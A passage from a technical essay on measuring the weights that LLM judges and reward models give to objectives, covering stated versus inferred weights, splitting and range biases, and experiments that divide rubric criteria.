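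The scaling factor is 3.054, not 3, because the comparisons are slightly inconsistent. They give safety twice the weight of cost and cost twice the weight of comfort, so safety should have four times the weight of comfort, but the fixed multiple allows only twice. When the inconsistency is too large, Yang and colleagues show the model its earlier answers and reasons, have it compare every pair again, and keep the new answers if they are more consistent. A tester should save the first answers, since this revision could remove the errors under study.

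On six benchmarks, weights that GPT-4.1 produced this way picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights or weights it gave directly. On RubricBench, for example, they picked it 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for equal weights and 77.8 per cent for weights given directly. Asking about all the pairs in a single query was less accurate. On JudgeBench, it lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 75.8 per cent, just below the 76.2 per cent for equal weights.

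These results show that the weights are useful for scoring, but not that GPT-4.1 would use them if it judged the answers as a whole. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the size of a weight. It stayed about the same as the multiple rose above 2, even though raising the multiple from 2 to 4 would increase safety's weight in the example from 0.49 to 0.64.

The fixed multiple is a bigger problem for splitting tests, because it turns a ranking into weights. Suppose a tester divides safety into two equal parts. If the model still ranks each part above cost, safety's total weight rises from 0.49 to 0.66. If it ranks each part below cost, as it should because half of 0.49 is less than 0.31, the total falls to 0.46. So even an unbiased model would appear to change its weights.

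The older analytic hierarchy process also uses a matrix of comparisons, but lets the ratios vary. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models follow the whole procedure on legal questions. Law students had trouble with it, and the researchers discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations for invalid or inconsistent criteria. Telling models to use the procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3 to 78.3 per cent but lowered that of Mistral and Llama 3. Since working out weights can change a model's verdicts, a tester should ask for weights and verdicts in separate conversations.

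### Working out a trade-off from choices

A tester can also avoid asking about weights altogether. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, models chose hotel rooms for a user. The researchers combined seven attributes into 480 possible rooms and paired them at random to make 240 choices. They then fitted a logit model, which for two options takes this form:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + Σ βₖ(xₖ(A) − xₖ(B)))

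Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and xₖ is a room's level on attribute k. The coefficient βₖ is the effect of one unit of that attribute on the log-odds of choosing room A. The constant a measures any tendency to choose the room listed first.

GPT-4o's coefficients were 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price, both per standard deviation. Club access is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so access adds 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 to the log-odds. Price has a standard deviation of HK$565.7, so each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 3.12 / 565.7 = 0.005515. In GPT-4o's choices, club access therefore offsets a price increase of about HK$1,349 a night (7.44 / 0.005515).

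Turning coefficients into weights requires each attribute's range. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so moving price from worst to best adds 1,600 × 0.005515 = 8.82 to the log-odds, compared with 7.44 for club access. Doing the same for the other five attributes and dividing each result by the total gives weights of 0.35 for price, 0.29 for club access, 0.15 for free cancellation and 0.21 for the remaining four attributes combined.

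Only the ratios between coefficients show the trade-offs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coefficient for club access was 9.94, much larger than GPT-4o's, but its price coefficient was larger still, so its implied willingness to pay for access was only HK$849. Its large coefficients mean that the attributes predicted its choices more reliably, not that it gave club access more weight.

The researchers then swapped the two rooms in every pair and repeated the fit. The value of club access changed by 9 to 18 per cent, depending on the language model. The value of a harbour view changed much more, falling from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama 3.3 70B and rising from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. Llama also favoured whichever room was listed first, an advantage worth about HK$957 a night by the same arithmetic as before.

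Changing the prompt's description of an attribute had an even larger effect. Removing a clause about the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. However, these edits changed the content as well as the length, and it is reasonable to pay more for a club that serves breakfast than for one with unspecified services. To test length alone, a tester would have to add words that contain no new information.

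Some choices are informative about the judge but don't provide weights, because they reveal no trade-off. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room. The logit model then has no unique solution, because the fit keeps improving as the price coefficient grows in magnitude. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room.

### Choosing informative pairs

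Careful selection of pairs makes a trade-off easier to measure. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues had models choose between ways of running an emergency department, where shorter waits required a minor injuries unit to open for more hours. Suppose one option has an average wait of 90 minutes and 60 opening hours a week, while another has 94 minutes and 48 hours. On the researchers' scales, the 4 minutes cover 0.267 of the waiting range, and the 12 hours cover 0.190 of the range of opening hours. The options tie if waiting has a weight of

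0.190 / (0.267 + 0.190) = 0.42

A consistent judge that chooses the shorter wait must give waiting a weight above 0.42. Other pairs have different break-even weights, so a well-spread set of pairs can bound the judge's weight from above and below.

The researchers used 24 pairs to estimate the weights and another 31 to test the predictions, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B mostly picked whichever option came first. A formula that used only the order predicted 85 to 90 per cent of its choices, as did one that also used the waits and opening hours. The fit still gave waiting a weight of 0.70 in the patient role and 1.00 in the physician and operations manager roles. The uncertainty intervals for the patient and physician weights ran from 0 to 1.

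The larger Qwen3.5-27B did better. In the patient and operations roles, the outcomes clearly improved the predictions, with weights of 0.75 and 0.64 on waiting. Boresta and colleagues also included pairs in which one option was better on both counts. The larger model always chose the better option, while the smaller one chose the worse option in 6 of 30 trials, and in all 6 the worse option came first.

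### Inferring weights from ordinary verdicts

Ordinary answers don't come with known attributes, as hotel rooms do, so in *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each judge assess the attributes itself. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked about every attribute with the answers in both orders and used the judge's reading only if it was the same both times. They then used logistic regression to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its own attribute readings.

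The main analysis left out two small models that chose the second answer about 80 per cent of the time when asked about attributes. For the other 19 models, the regression predicted about 82 per cent of verdicts. The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. But each judge's weights were similar when the researchers fitted them to separate halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Within single datasets, agreement between halves was much lower, from 0.19 to 0.78, probably partly because the samples were smaller.

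These weights only partly suit a splitting or range test. The readings record which answer has more of an attribute but not how much more, so the weights have no defined range. Some attributes also overlap, such as depth, explanatory depth, detail level, elaboration and completeness, and a regression can divide the weight among them in many ways. The judges may therefore still take depth into account, even though it had the smallest average weight of the 87 attributes. A splitting test should use a few clearly distinct objectives, or at least add up the weights of related attributes.

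Cao and colleagues also kept the judges' readings fixed and refitted the weights to match the datasets' own labels, which mostly record human preferences. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, but the refitted weights describe the labels rather than the judge.

For four judges, they compared refitted weights with a rubric given to the judge. The rubric named the six attributes with the largest refitted weights but included no numerical weights. Refitted weights on the same six attributes beat the rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points for three judges, and the two methods performed about equally for the fourth.

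The rubric had an unpredictable effect on the weights behind the verdicts. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the weights fitted to the labels, the score for Qwen3.5-27B's inferred weights rose from 51 to 72. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 59 to 54, even though its verdicts agreed with the labels more often. Putting a criterion in a rubric therefore doesn't determine how much it counts, so a tester has to measure its weight. Numerical weights in the rubric might give more control, but this comparison didn't include them.

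### Why reward models allow only inferred weights

A reward model outputs only a score, so a tester can't get its weights by asking for them. The tester could have it score the sentence "safety matters more than cost", but that score wouldn't show how much safety affects the model's other scores.

In one respect, though, inferring weights is easier with a reward model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other, so a tester can calculate the log-odds directly from the scores instead of estimating them from many separate choices.

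The tester still needs answers that differ on chosen objectives and as little else as possible. Suppose a user asks how to strip paint from a table. The tester writes four answers of similar length and style, which recommend either a safe or an unsafe method and either cheap or expensive materials. Here are some invented scores:

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Safe | 1.7 | 2.1 |

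Safety adds 1.2 to the score whatever the cost, and cheapness adds 0.4 whatever the safety, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the safe, cheap answer had scored only 1.7, cheapness would add 0.4 to an unsafe answer and nothing to a safe one, and no single pair of weights would describe the model. The tester therefore needs scores for all four answers, and for many different requests.

The RM-Bench benchmark offers right and wrong answers in three styles each, but Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the right answer was plain and the wrong one was long and heavily formatted. The refitted weights raised average agreement with the labels from 65 to 94 per cent, probably because style alone was almost enough to identify the right answer. Correctness and brevity always change together in such pairs, so the weights can't separate their effects.

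A tester can run the same tests on a reward model as on a judge. The tester describes both buses in the prompt, has the reward model score the replies "Bus A" and "Bus B", and treats the difference in scores as the strength of the preference. The tester can then compare the two kinds of system on identical decisions, although a reward model trained on full answers may score such short replies less reliably.

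### When stated and inferred weights disagree

Stated and inferred weights can differ simply because they refer to different ranges. In GPT-4o's hotel choices, club access was worth HK$1,349, so price had about 1.2 times the weight of club access over a price range of HK$1,600. If GPT-4o rated price as three times as important as club access when asked, that rating would be correct for a price range of about HK$4,000. A swing question that states the actual price range would show whether the difference in ranges explains the gap.

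If the gap remains, the tester can use both sets of weights to predict choices not used to estimate either set. If the inferred weights predict better, the stated weights don't describe how the model chooses. The stated weights may still matter if developers put them into a scoring formula, so the tester should report a bias in stated weights separately from a bias in choices.

Sometimes two sets of weights will make predictions too similar to show which set better describes a judge. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's fitted weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of verdicts predicted correctly fell only from 82.2 to 79.9 per cent. Pairs on which the two sets of weights predict different winners would be a better test.

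The healthcare experiments don't show how often stated and inferred weights disagree, because Boresta and colleagues collected ratings for one problem and choices for another, from different sizes of Qwen model. A direct comparison would need the same model, objectives and ranges.

### What counts as a stable weight

For these tests, a weight is stable enough if it changes less between equivalent descriptions than between the descriptions under comparison. Repeating an identical question isn't enough to establish this, because the answer may depend on the order of the options. When Boresta and colleagues repeated a question with the options in the same order, the models made the same choice 75 to 90 per cent of the time, but this fell to 19 to 61 per cent of pairs when the researchers reversed the order.

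In the hotel results, swapping the order of the rooms cut Llama's value for a view by 62 per cent. A tester who used only one order could easily mistake a change of that size for a splitting effect. Rewording the prompts also produced a wide spread of values for Llama, some of them negative, while Gemini's results were the steadiest.

Before splitting an objective or changing a range, a tester should estimate every weight several times, using both option orders, different wordings and a fresh set of pairs. A later change in a weight is evidence of bias only if it exceeds the spread of these estimates. The weights should also predict new choices better than option order does, and the judge should reliably choose an option that is better on every objective. If a judge fails these checks, it is better to report that it has no measurable weight than to report the fitted number.

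The type of system determines which measures are possible:

| System | Stated weights | Inferred weights | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that chooses between two options or answers | Points, swing questions or pairwise importance comparisons | Logit model fitted to choices | The judge may favour one position |
| Judge that grades one answer at a time | Same as above | Regression of grades on the levels of each objective | A coarse response scale can hide small differences |
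| Judge that gives one overall rating from a rubric | Same as above | Regression of ratings on which criteria the answers meet | Naming a criterion doesn't fix its weight |
| Model that sets rubric weights for a formula | The weights it supplies | None from the formula; requires separate verdicts from the model | A fixed multiple turns rankings into weights |
| Reward model | None | Score differences between answers that vary on chosen objectives | Features that always change together are inseparable |

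## Testing for splitting effects

A splitting test gives one judge two descriptions of the same decision, one listing an objective as a whole and the other listing its parts separately. If the judge gives the objective a different total weight in each, the number of items listed has affected its judgment. By early December 2026, no published study appeared to have run this test on a language-model judge or a reward model. Related studies, such as those that divide a rubric's criteria and regrade the same answers, help in designing the test.

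### Two descriptions with one meaning

The tester needs an objective whose value is the sum of the values of its parts. Safety can be split into crash protection, braking and fire resistance if an improvement in one is worth the same whatever the level of the other two. A criterion such as "has a ramp or a lift" is unsuitable because either feature earns full credit, so adding the other gains nothing.

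The parts should also leave nothing out and should not overlap. Qian and colleagues built similar checks into their rubric generator, which rejects a set of sub-criteria that misses part of the parent criterion or covers the same thing twice.

Replacing "safety" with three headings does two things at once. It lengthens the list, and it tells the judge what safety consists of. A third description separates these effects:

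- Whole: safety, cost, comfort
- Spelled out: safety (crash protection, braking and fire resistance), cost, comfort
- Divided: crash protection, braking, fire resistance, cost, comfort

The facts about the two buses are the same in every version. If salience causes the bias, safety should already gain weight in the spelled-out version. If the judge starts from equal weights for all headings, safety should gain weight only in the divided version. The divided list may also contain more words, so the test needs a control text of the same length.

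People should then check that the descriptions are equivalent, because models disagree about this. When Dixit and Hosseini asked two models to audit 150 criteria that a program had divided, one model accepted 27 per cent of the divisions and the other accepted 73 per cent. The checkers should see both lists without knowing what the test is about, and say whether anything counts under one but not the other. They can also rate a few buses on safety overall and on each part. If two buses get the same ratings on every part but different ratings overall, the list of parts is missing something.

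To keep the judge from reading importance into the extra headings, the prompt can say that a clerk chose them for filing and that their number has no significance. This statement in the prompt may itself reduce the bias, so the tester should run the comparison with and without it.

### Running the comparison

Weights and verdicts again come from separate conversations. Each prompt should contain only one decision, because combining several would add noise. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested five models on two tasks and found that a judge's verdict on an item depended on the other items in the prompt. The effect of the item's position was clearly above zero in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, and the effect of which other items were present was clear in six.

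The tester measures the change in weight by adding up the weights of safety's parts in the divided version and subtracting safety's weight in the undivided version. The difference counts as a splitting effect only if it exceeds how much the weight normally varies across wordings.

A test based on a judge's verdicts needs close decisions, because a small change in weight can't reverse a large lead. The tester can find them by raising the price of Bus A, the safer bus, in steps until the judge switches to Bus B. Suppose the judge switches when Bus A costs €18,000 more than Bus B if safety is listed as one attribute, and €26,000 more if it is divided into several. Dividing safety has then made the same safety advantage worth €8,000 more to the judge. With a reward model, the tester can skip the price steps and compare the gap between the scores for "Bus A" and "Bus B" under the two descriptions.

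The tester should analyse each judge separately, because averages across models could mislead in the way that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen described for people.

### What an equal-weight anchor predicts

Jacobi and Hobbs proposed an equal-weight anchor in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, and a simple version of it gives exact predictions for a judge.

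Suppose the judge sees n headings. It starts by giving each one a weight of 1/n, then moves part of the way towards its true weights. Let a be the anchor's share of the final weight, so that a = 0 means no anchoring and a = 1 means the judge simply counts headings. An objective with true weight w gets

a/n + (1 − a)w

Now divide this objective into k parts. The list has n + k − 1 headings, k of which belong to the objective, so the parts together get

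ak/(n + k − 1) + (1 − a)w

The term with the true weight is the same in both expressions and cancels when we subtract:

shift = a[k/(n + k − 1) − 1/n]

If a judge has true weights of 0.40 for safety, 0.35 for cost and 0.25 for comfort, and a = 0.5, then with three headings safety gets 0.5/3 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.367. Splitting safety into two parts makes four headings and raises its total weight to 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45.

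This is enough to change the winner. Suppose Bus A leads Bus B by 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale for safety, and by the same amount on each of its parts, but trails by 0.4 on cost and 0.8 on comfort. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up gives Bus A's overall lead:

Whole: 0.367 × 0.8 − 0.342 × 0.4 − 0.292 × 0.8 = −0.077

Divided: 0.45 × 0.8 − 0.30 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = +0.04

Bus B wins when safety is a single criterion, and Bus A wins when safety is split. With the true weights, Bus B would win by 0.02. Neither description produces the true weights, since 0.367 is too low for safety and 0.45 is too high. The test can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not which of its two answers is closer to the one it would give without the anchor.

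Here is what the same judge would do with other divisions:

| Headings for safety, cost and comfort | Safety | Cost | Comfort | Bus A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.292 | −0.077 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.250 | +0.040 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 | +0.110 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.533 | 0.258 | 0.208 | +0.157 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.375 | −0.160 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.050 |
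| 2, 2, 2 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.292 | −0.077 |

A tester should run all of these, because each rules something out. Dividing safety into more parts should keep raising its weight, but by less each time. A tester can estimate the parameter *a* from the division into two parts, then check whether it predicts the results for three and four parts.

Splitting comfort, the rival objective, should help Bus B. If splitting safety helps Bus A but splitting comfort doesn't help Bus B, the judge may just respond strongly to words about safety. Splitting all three objectives in two should not change the result. If it does, longer lists must affect the judge in some other way.

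The formula also predicts that the shift doesn't depend on an objective's true weight. Safety and comfort each gain 0.083 when split in two, even though this judge gives safety more weight. If heavily weighted objectives gain more than lightly weighted ones, the simple anchor is the wrong explanation.

The test is most sensitive when the rubric has few criteria. With 20 criteria, splitting one in two would shift its weight by only 0.023 for the same judge.

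### Two advocates

The person who divides an objective may gain from dividing it. To test whether this sways a judge, the tester writes two briefs with the same facts, one for the seller of each bus. The brief for Bus A divides safety into three parts and leaves comfort whole, while the brief for Bus B divides comfort into three parts and leaves safety whole. The judge reads both briefs and picks a bus.

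The anchor formula doesn't determine the result here. A judge that adopted the first seller's list would favour Bus A by 0.11, and one that adopted the other list would favour Bus B by 0.21. A judge given both lists might use whichever came last, merge them, or detect the tactic and penalise the seller for it.

The test therefore needs four versions: neither seller divides an objective, only the seller of Bus A does, only the seller of Bus B does, or both do. The judge should see each version with the briefs in both orders. If a seller wins more often when it divides its bus's strong point, the tactic works on this judge. The tester should also have the sellers swap lists, to check that the headings made the difference and not the sellers' other wording.

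### Three changes that look alike

Dividing a criterion can change a score because the judge weights the objective differently, because it reaches different verdicts on individual items, or because the scoring formula treats several items differently from one. All three could pass for a splitting effect, but only the change in weights is a splitting bias. A tester can isolate each:

| What changes | How to isolate it |
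|---|---|
| The judge's weights | Give the judge settled results for every item and have it choose the winner |
| The judge's verdicts on items | Have it check the whole criterion and each part in separate prompts, then compare the verdicts |
| The arithmetic | Save one set of item verdicts and recalculate the score under each formula |

A judge's verdicts can change even when the wording of the items stays the same. Qian and colleagues edited answers so that each broke known criteria, then had two judges identify the broken criteria. Showing the judge the headings above each criterion raised the share of answers for which it listed exactly the right violations. The gain appeared in all six comparisons and ranged from 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Having the judge first pick the branches likely to contain a violation, and then check only those, lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by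 up to 7.5 points, because a judge that skipped a branch missed every violation in it.

A splitting test could therefore go wrong if the judge sees the word "safety" above the three parts in one version but not in another. It is best to show the parent heading in every version or in none, or to treat its presence as a separate condition.

### Dividing medical rubrics and regrading the answers

Dixit and Hosseini's regrading experiment is the most thorough study of splitting existing criteria. Their main benchmark was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum available.

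They divided bundled criteria, which put several requirements into one item, so that a bundle worth P points with N branches became N criteria worth P/N points each. For a bundle worth 6 points with three branches, the arithmetic works like this:

| Type of bundle | Branches the answer meets | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | One | 6 | 2 |
| All of three | Two | 0 | 4 |
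| Penalty for at least one of three | One | −6 | −2 |

Splitting either/or bundles should therefore lower scores, splitting all-of bundles should raise them, and penalties should reverse both effects. The results on HealthBench Professional matched these predictions. On conversations with a split either/or bundle, scores fell by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded those same answers, and by 8.2 points for answers from GLM-5.2. Splitting all-of bundles raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained them. Across the whole benchmark, splitting either/or bundles lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting all-of bundles raised them by 2.7 points.

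The verdicts on individual branches show where the drop came from. Dixit and Hosseini could separate the branches of 219 either/or bundles. In 52 of these, the answer met exactly one branch, as in the first row of the table.

On LiveMedBench, which has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, the effects went in the same directions but were much smaller. Dividing either/or bundles lowered the average score by 0.43 and 0.58 points for the two sets of answers, and dividing all-of bundles raised it by less than 0.2. Answers met exactly one branch of an either/or bundle only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent on HealthBench Professional, so fewer items could change value. The divisions were also less reliable, because LiveMedBench has no standard phrase for bundles and the researchers used a rule-based program to find them. The two auditing models disagreed about the program's output.

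On MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, dividing the bundles mostly raised scores. With Qwen3.8 27B as the judge, the scores of all four answering models rose, by 0.45 to 1.42 points. With GLM-5.3 Flash as the judge, three rose and the fourth barely changed. The effect reversed because penalties made up 53 per cent of the either/or bundles on this benchmark, compared with 11 per cent on HealthBench Professional.

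Dividing the bundles hardly changed the models' rankings. Dixit and Hosseini had two judges grade six models on 512 conversations from HealthBench Professional. Dividing all the bundles lowered every model's score by 0.6 to 2.9 points but left the order the same under both judges. The four models on MentalHealthBench also kept their order. When the researchers added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge. But a ranking averages over hundreds of conversations, so it can stay the same even when dividing the bundles changes which of two answers scores higher in a particular conversation. Such changes matter when developers use the scores to choose between answers.

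These results mainly show the effect of arithmetic, because the researchers fixed the points and the judge never set any weights. The two versions also differ in meaning. If a physician wants an answer to mention at least one of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one fully meets the original rule. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that this rule may be exactly what the physician intended.

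They also argue that the judge's leniency can't explain the changes, because a more lenient or stricter judge would move both types of bundle in the same direction. This rules out a general change in leniency, but not every change in verdicts. For example, a judge might be lenient when it reads "at least one of", strict when it reads "all of", and more neutral when it sees the parts separately.

A tester can apply the original rule to the separate verdicts to see whether splitting a criterion changed the judge's assessment or only the point total. Suppose a judge accepts an answer on a 6-point criterion that requires at least one of three branches, then rejects all three when it scores them separately for 2 points each. Applying the "at least one" rule to the separate verdicts gives 0 points instead of 6, so the judge's assessment of the answer has changed. If it had accepted one branch,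 the rule would still give 6 points, and the split rubric would give 2 only because the points were divided.

### Judges that count criteria

The closest evidence about the judge's own weighting comes from Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They gave judges the exact results of comparing two answers on five pass-or-fail criteria. The judges didn't have to assess any text, and no formula combined the results.

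Under the instructions, an answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to say that the rubric didn't determine a winner. The instructions explicitly ruled out majority voting. Six open models with reasoning switched off got every clear win and every tie right. But when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 cases, depending on the model.

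Many of these choices depended on which answer came first, so Pan and colleagues swapped the answers and looked at the cases where a judge picked the same one both times. In all 577 of these cases across the models, the judge picked the answer that was better on more criteria. When the criteria were evenly divided, no judge ever picked the same answer both times.

A judge that decides by counting criteria has an a of 1 in the anchor formula, and dividing an objective could easily reverse its verdict. However, Pan and colleagues didn't divide any objectives, and stable choices made up at most 13 per cent of any model's conflicts. The prompts also didn't indicate that any criterion mattered more than another, so a judge that had to name a winner had little basis for choosing one besides the count.

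Reasoning made a large difference. On a test with every possible combination of results, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. The stronger GPT-6.1-sol never broke it in 400 judgments of actual answers. When the rubric didn't say how to settle conflicts, the same model named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption it was relying on. Capable judges can follow a rule about trade-offs, but they often use their own when the rubric doesn't give one, and splitting could influence the rule they choose.

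This format is easy to turn into a splitting test. The tester tells the judge that Bus A is better on safety and worse on cost and comfort, then gives the same results with safety divided into three headings. A second version can also state that safety as a whole counts for 40 per cent of the decision, however many headings describe it, so that any change in the verdict is clearly a mistake. Both versions are worth running, because a judge could apply stated weights perfectly and still give safety more weight for having more headings when it has to choose the weights itself.

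### Remedies as extra conditions

Decision analysts have tried to reduce splitting bias in people, and a tester can add their methods to the experiment. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list it among the biases that are difficult to correct. They recommend using hierarchical weighting, asking for ratios instead of having people distribute points, and avoiding divisions that produce parts with very different weights. To test a remedy, the tester uses it with both the whole and the divided description and checks whether the gap between the results shrinks.

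A tester can ask the judge to set weights for safety, cost and comfort before it sees safety split into parts, and then to divide safety's weight among those parts. This guarantees consistent stated weights but may not affect the judge's choices, so the tester should also ask for a verdict after showing the judge the parts.

In hierarchical weighting, the judge may see the whole tree of criteria from the start. *CritLens* (2026) describes a tool in which a model writes four to six main criteria with two to four parts each, compares the items within each group in pairs, and multiplies the weights down the tree. Because the model writes the parts before it compares the main criteria, the parts could still influence the weights of the main criteria.

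In Jacobi and Hobbs's account, the anchor applies within each group, so the judge in the example would give safety a weight of 0.367 however many parts it was divided into. Regrouping the objectives would change that weight. If someone puts cost and comfort together in a branch called "everyday use", there are two branches, safety with a true weight of 0.40 and everyday use with 0.60. Safety then gets 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45, the same as when it was divided in two, and Bus A wins again. A test of hierarchical weighting should therefore include trees that group the objectives differently.

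**Explaining the bias.** Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training on local residents and students who were weighting objectives for regulating a lake and river system. For a judge, the prompt can include a short explanation of the bias. Warnings have often failed with people, but a model that follows instructions closely might respond better, or might overcorrect and give the parts too little weight.

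**Removing overlapping criteria** stops a rubric from rewarding the same thing twice, but it can't fix splitting bias by itself. Crash protection, braking and fire resistance don't overlap, so there is nothing to remove. The method also depends on recognising overlap. Dixit and Hosseini used two models to look for repeated requirements in 200 rubrics. One found them in 8.5 per cent and the other in 3.5 per cent, with only moderate agreement about which rubrics had them. *Many Voices, One Reward* warns that having a model merge criteria adds another judgment that may be biased. A tester can check a filter by adding "stops quickly in an emergency" to a list that already includes braking and fire resistance. A good filter should remove the new item and keep fire resistance.

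**Weighting by correlation.** *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to criteria that the same answers tend to meet. The method transforms the scores to make them uncorrelated, then weights the transformed scores equally. This gives the original criteria weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a column of ones, where Σ is the criteria's covariance matrix.

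Some algebra shows how far this helps. Suppose k parts all have the same correlation ρ with one another and none with the other criteria, and every criterion has a variance of 1. For each unit of weight on an unrelated criterion, the parts together get

k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If safety is split into three parts with a correlation of 0.8, the parts together get 1.86 units instead of 3. With one unit each for cost and comfort, safety's share falls from 60 to 48 per cent, well above the 33 per cent it would have as one of three equally weighted criteria. Even perfect correlation lowers it only to 46 per cent. If the parts are uncorrelated, the method makes no adjustment, although they may still belong to the same objective.

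The effect on accuracy is also mixed. This method performed best overall among the earlier weighting methods Yang and colleagues tested, but it beat equal weights by only 0.9 points on RubricBench. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, it lowered one judge's accuracy by 1.0 point and raised another's by 0.3.

### Why developers divide criteria anyway

Despite these risks, fine-grained rubrics can make judges more accurate. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which use one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Narrow questions leave less room for interpretation and show developers where an answer failed.

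In *RubricRAG*, judges from the Qwen family chose between good and bad answers to health questions. They were most accurate with criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question. Broad criteria produced many ties because the judges marked both answers as meeting them. But the test was fairly easy. The researchers created the bad answers by having a model follow criteria for unrelated questions, so criteria about the actual question would expose them. The question-specific criteria also differed from the broad ones in content, so the result doesn't show that splitting alone helped.

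Shen and colleagues generate eight sample answers and have a model divide any existing criterion that more than two of the answers meet. They then remove criteria that overlap or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. This increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 70.0 per cent with equal weights and 73.3 per cent with weights based on correlation. But accuracy was only 42.9 per cent, lower than with no rubric, when the criteria were written from the question alone. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better criteria and not just more of them.

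Their method also shows how splitting can distort a rubric unintentionally. How often a criterion is divided depends on how many sample answers meet it, not on its importance. If most answers are polite, the model may divide politeness repeatedly, and under equal weights each division would give politeness a larger share of the score.

An older experiment compares the benefit of division with the harm done by poor weights. In *HD-EVAL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 divide evaluation tasks into up to three levels of criteria and score texts on every criterion. They then trained a small model on human ratings to combine the scores. On SFHOT, a set of sentences generated from data about hotels, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.436 without division. It rose to 0.510 with divided criteria and learned weights, but fell to 0.406 when the researchers averaged the scores instead.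 On their summarisation and conversation benchmarks, averaging still beat no division, though learned weights did better.

Weights also matter when developers train models on rubric scores. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same method but different weights. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 16.7 to 19.1 per cent with equal weights, and to 23.5 per cent with weights based on pairwise comparisons.

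Developers can use detailed criteria and still keep weights stable by fixing an objective's total weight before dividing it. If safety has a weight of 0.40, its parts share that 0.40 however many there are. Safety's total weight in the scoring formula then doesn't grow with the number of parts, as long as the parts together cover the same objective. This doesn't help when a judge gives a single overall rating, because no formula then applies the weights.

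## Testing for range effects

A consistent judge adjusts its stated weights when a range changes but keeps its preference between the same two options. A judge can meet one of these requirements and fail the other, so each needs its own test. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published either test on a language-model judge or a reward model, but several experiments are similar enough to help in designing them.

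### Weighting again after a range changes

In a reweighting test, the judge sets weights twice, with a different range for one objective the second time. Suppose a town is comparing buses on price and stopping distance. In the first prompt, prices run from €250,000 to €300,000 and stopping distances from 12 to 18 metres, and the judge gives each objective a weight of 0.5. In the second prompt, prices run only from €262,500 to €287,500. The price range has halved, so T is 0.5 and the required weight on price is

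(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.333

Suppose the judge lowers the weight only to 0.45. The odds started at 1 and should have fallen to 0.5, but they fell to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. The range sensitivity index is therefore

RSI = (0.818 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 0.36

The second prompt keeps the same middle price, so the judge can't be reacting to buses that are cheaper on average. It should also go in a new conversation, because seeing its old weight of 0.5 might be enough to keep the judge close to it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier score can remain in the text a judge reads later, for example as a tag on a revised draft.

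The RSI treats narrowing and widening differently. If the price range doubles and the judge raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.55, the RSI is only 0.22, although the weight moved by the same amount as before. Taking logarithms removes the asymmetry:

s = [ln odds(observed) − ln odds(original)] / ln T

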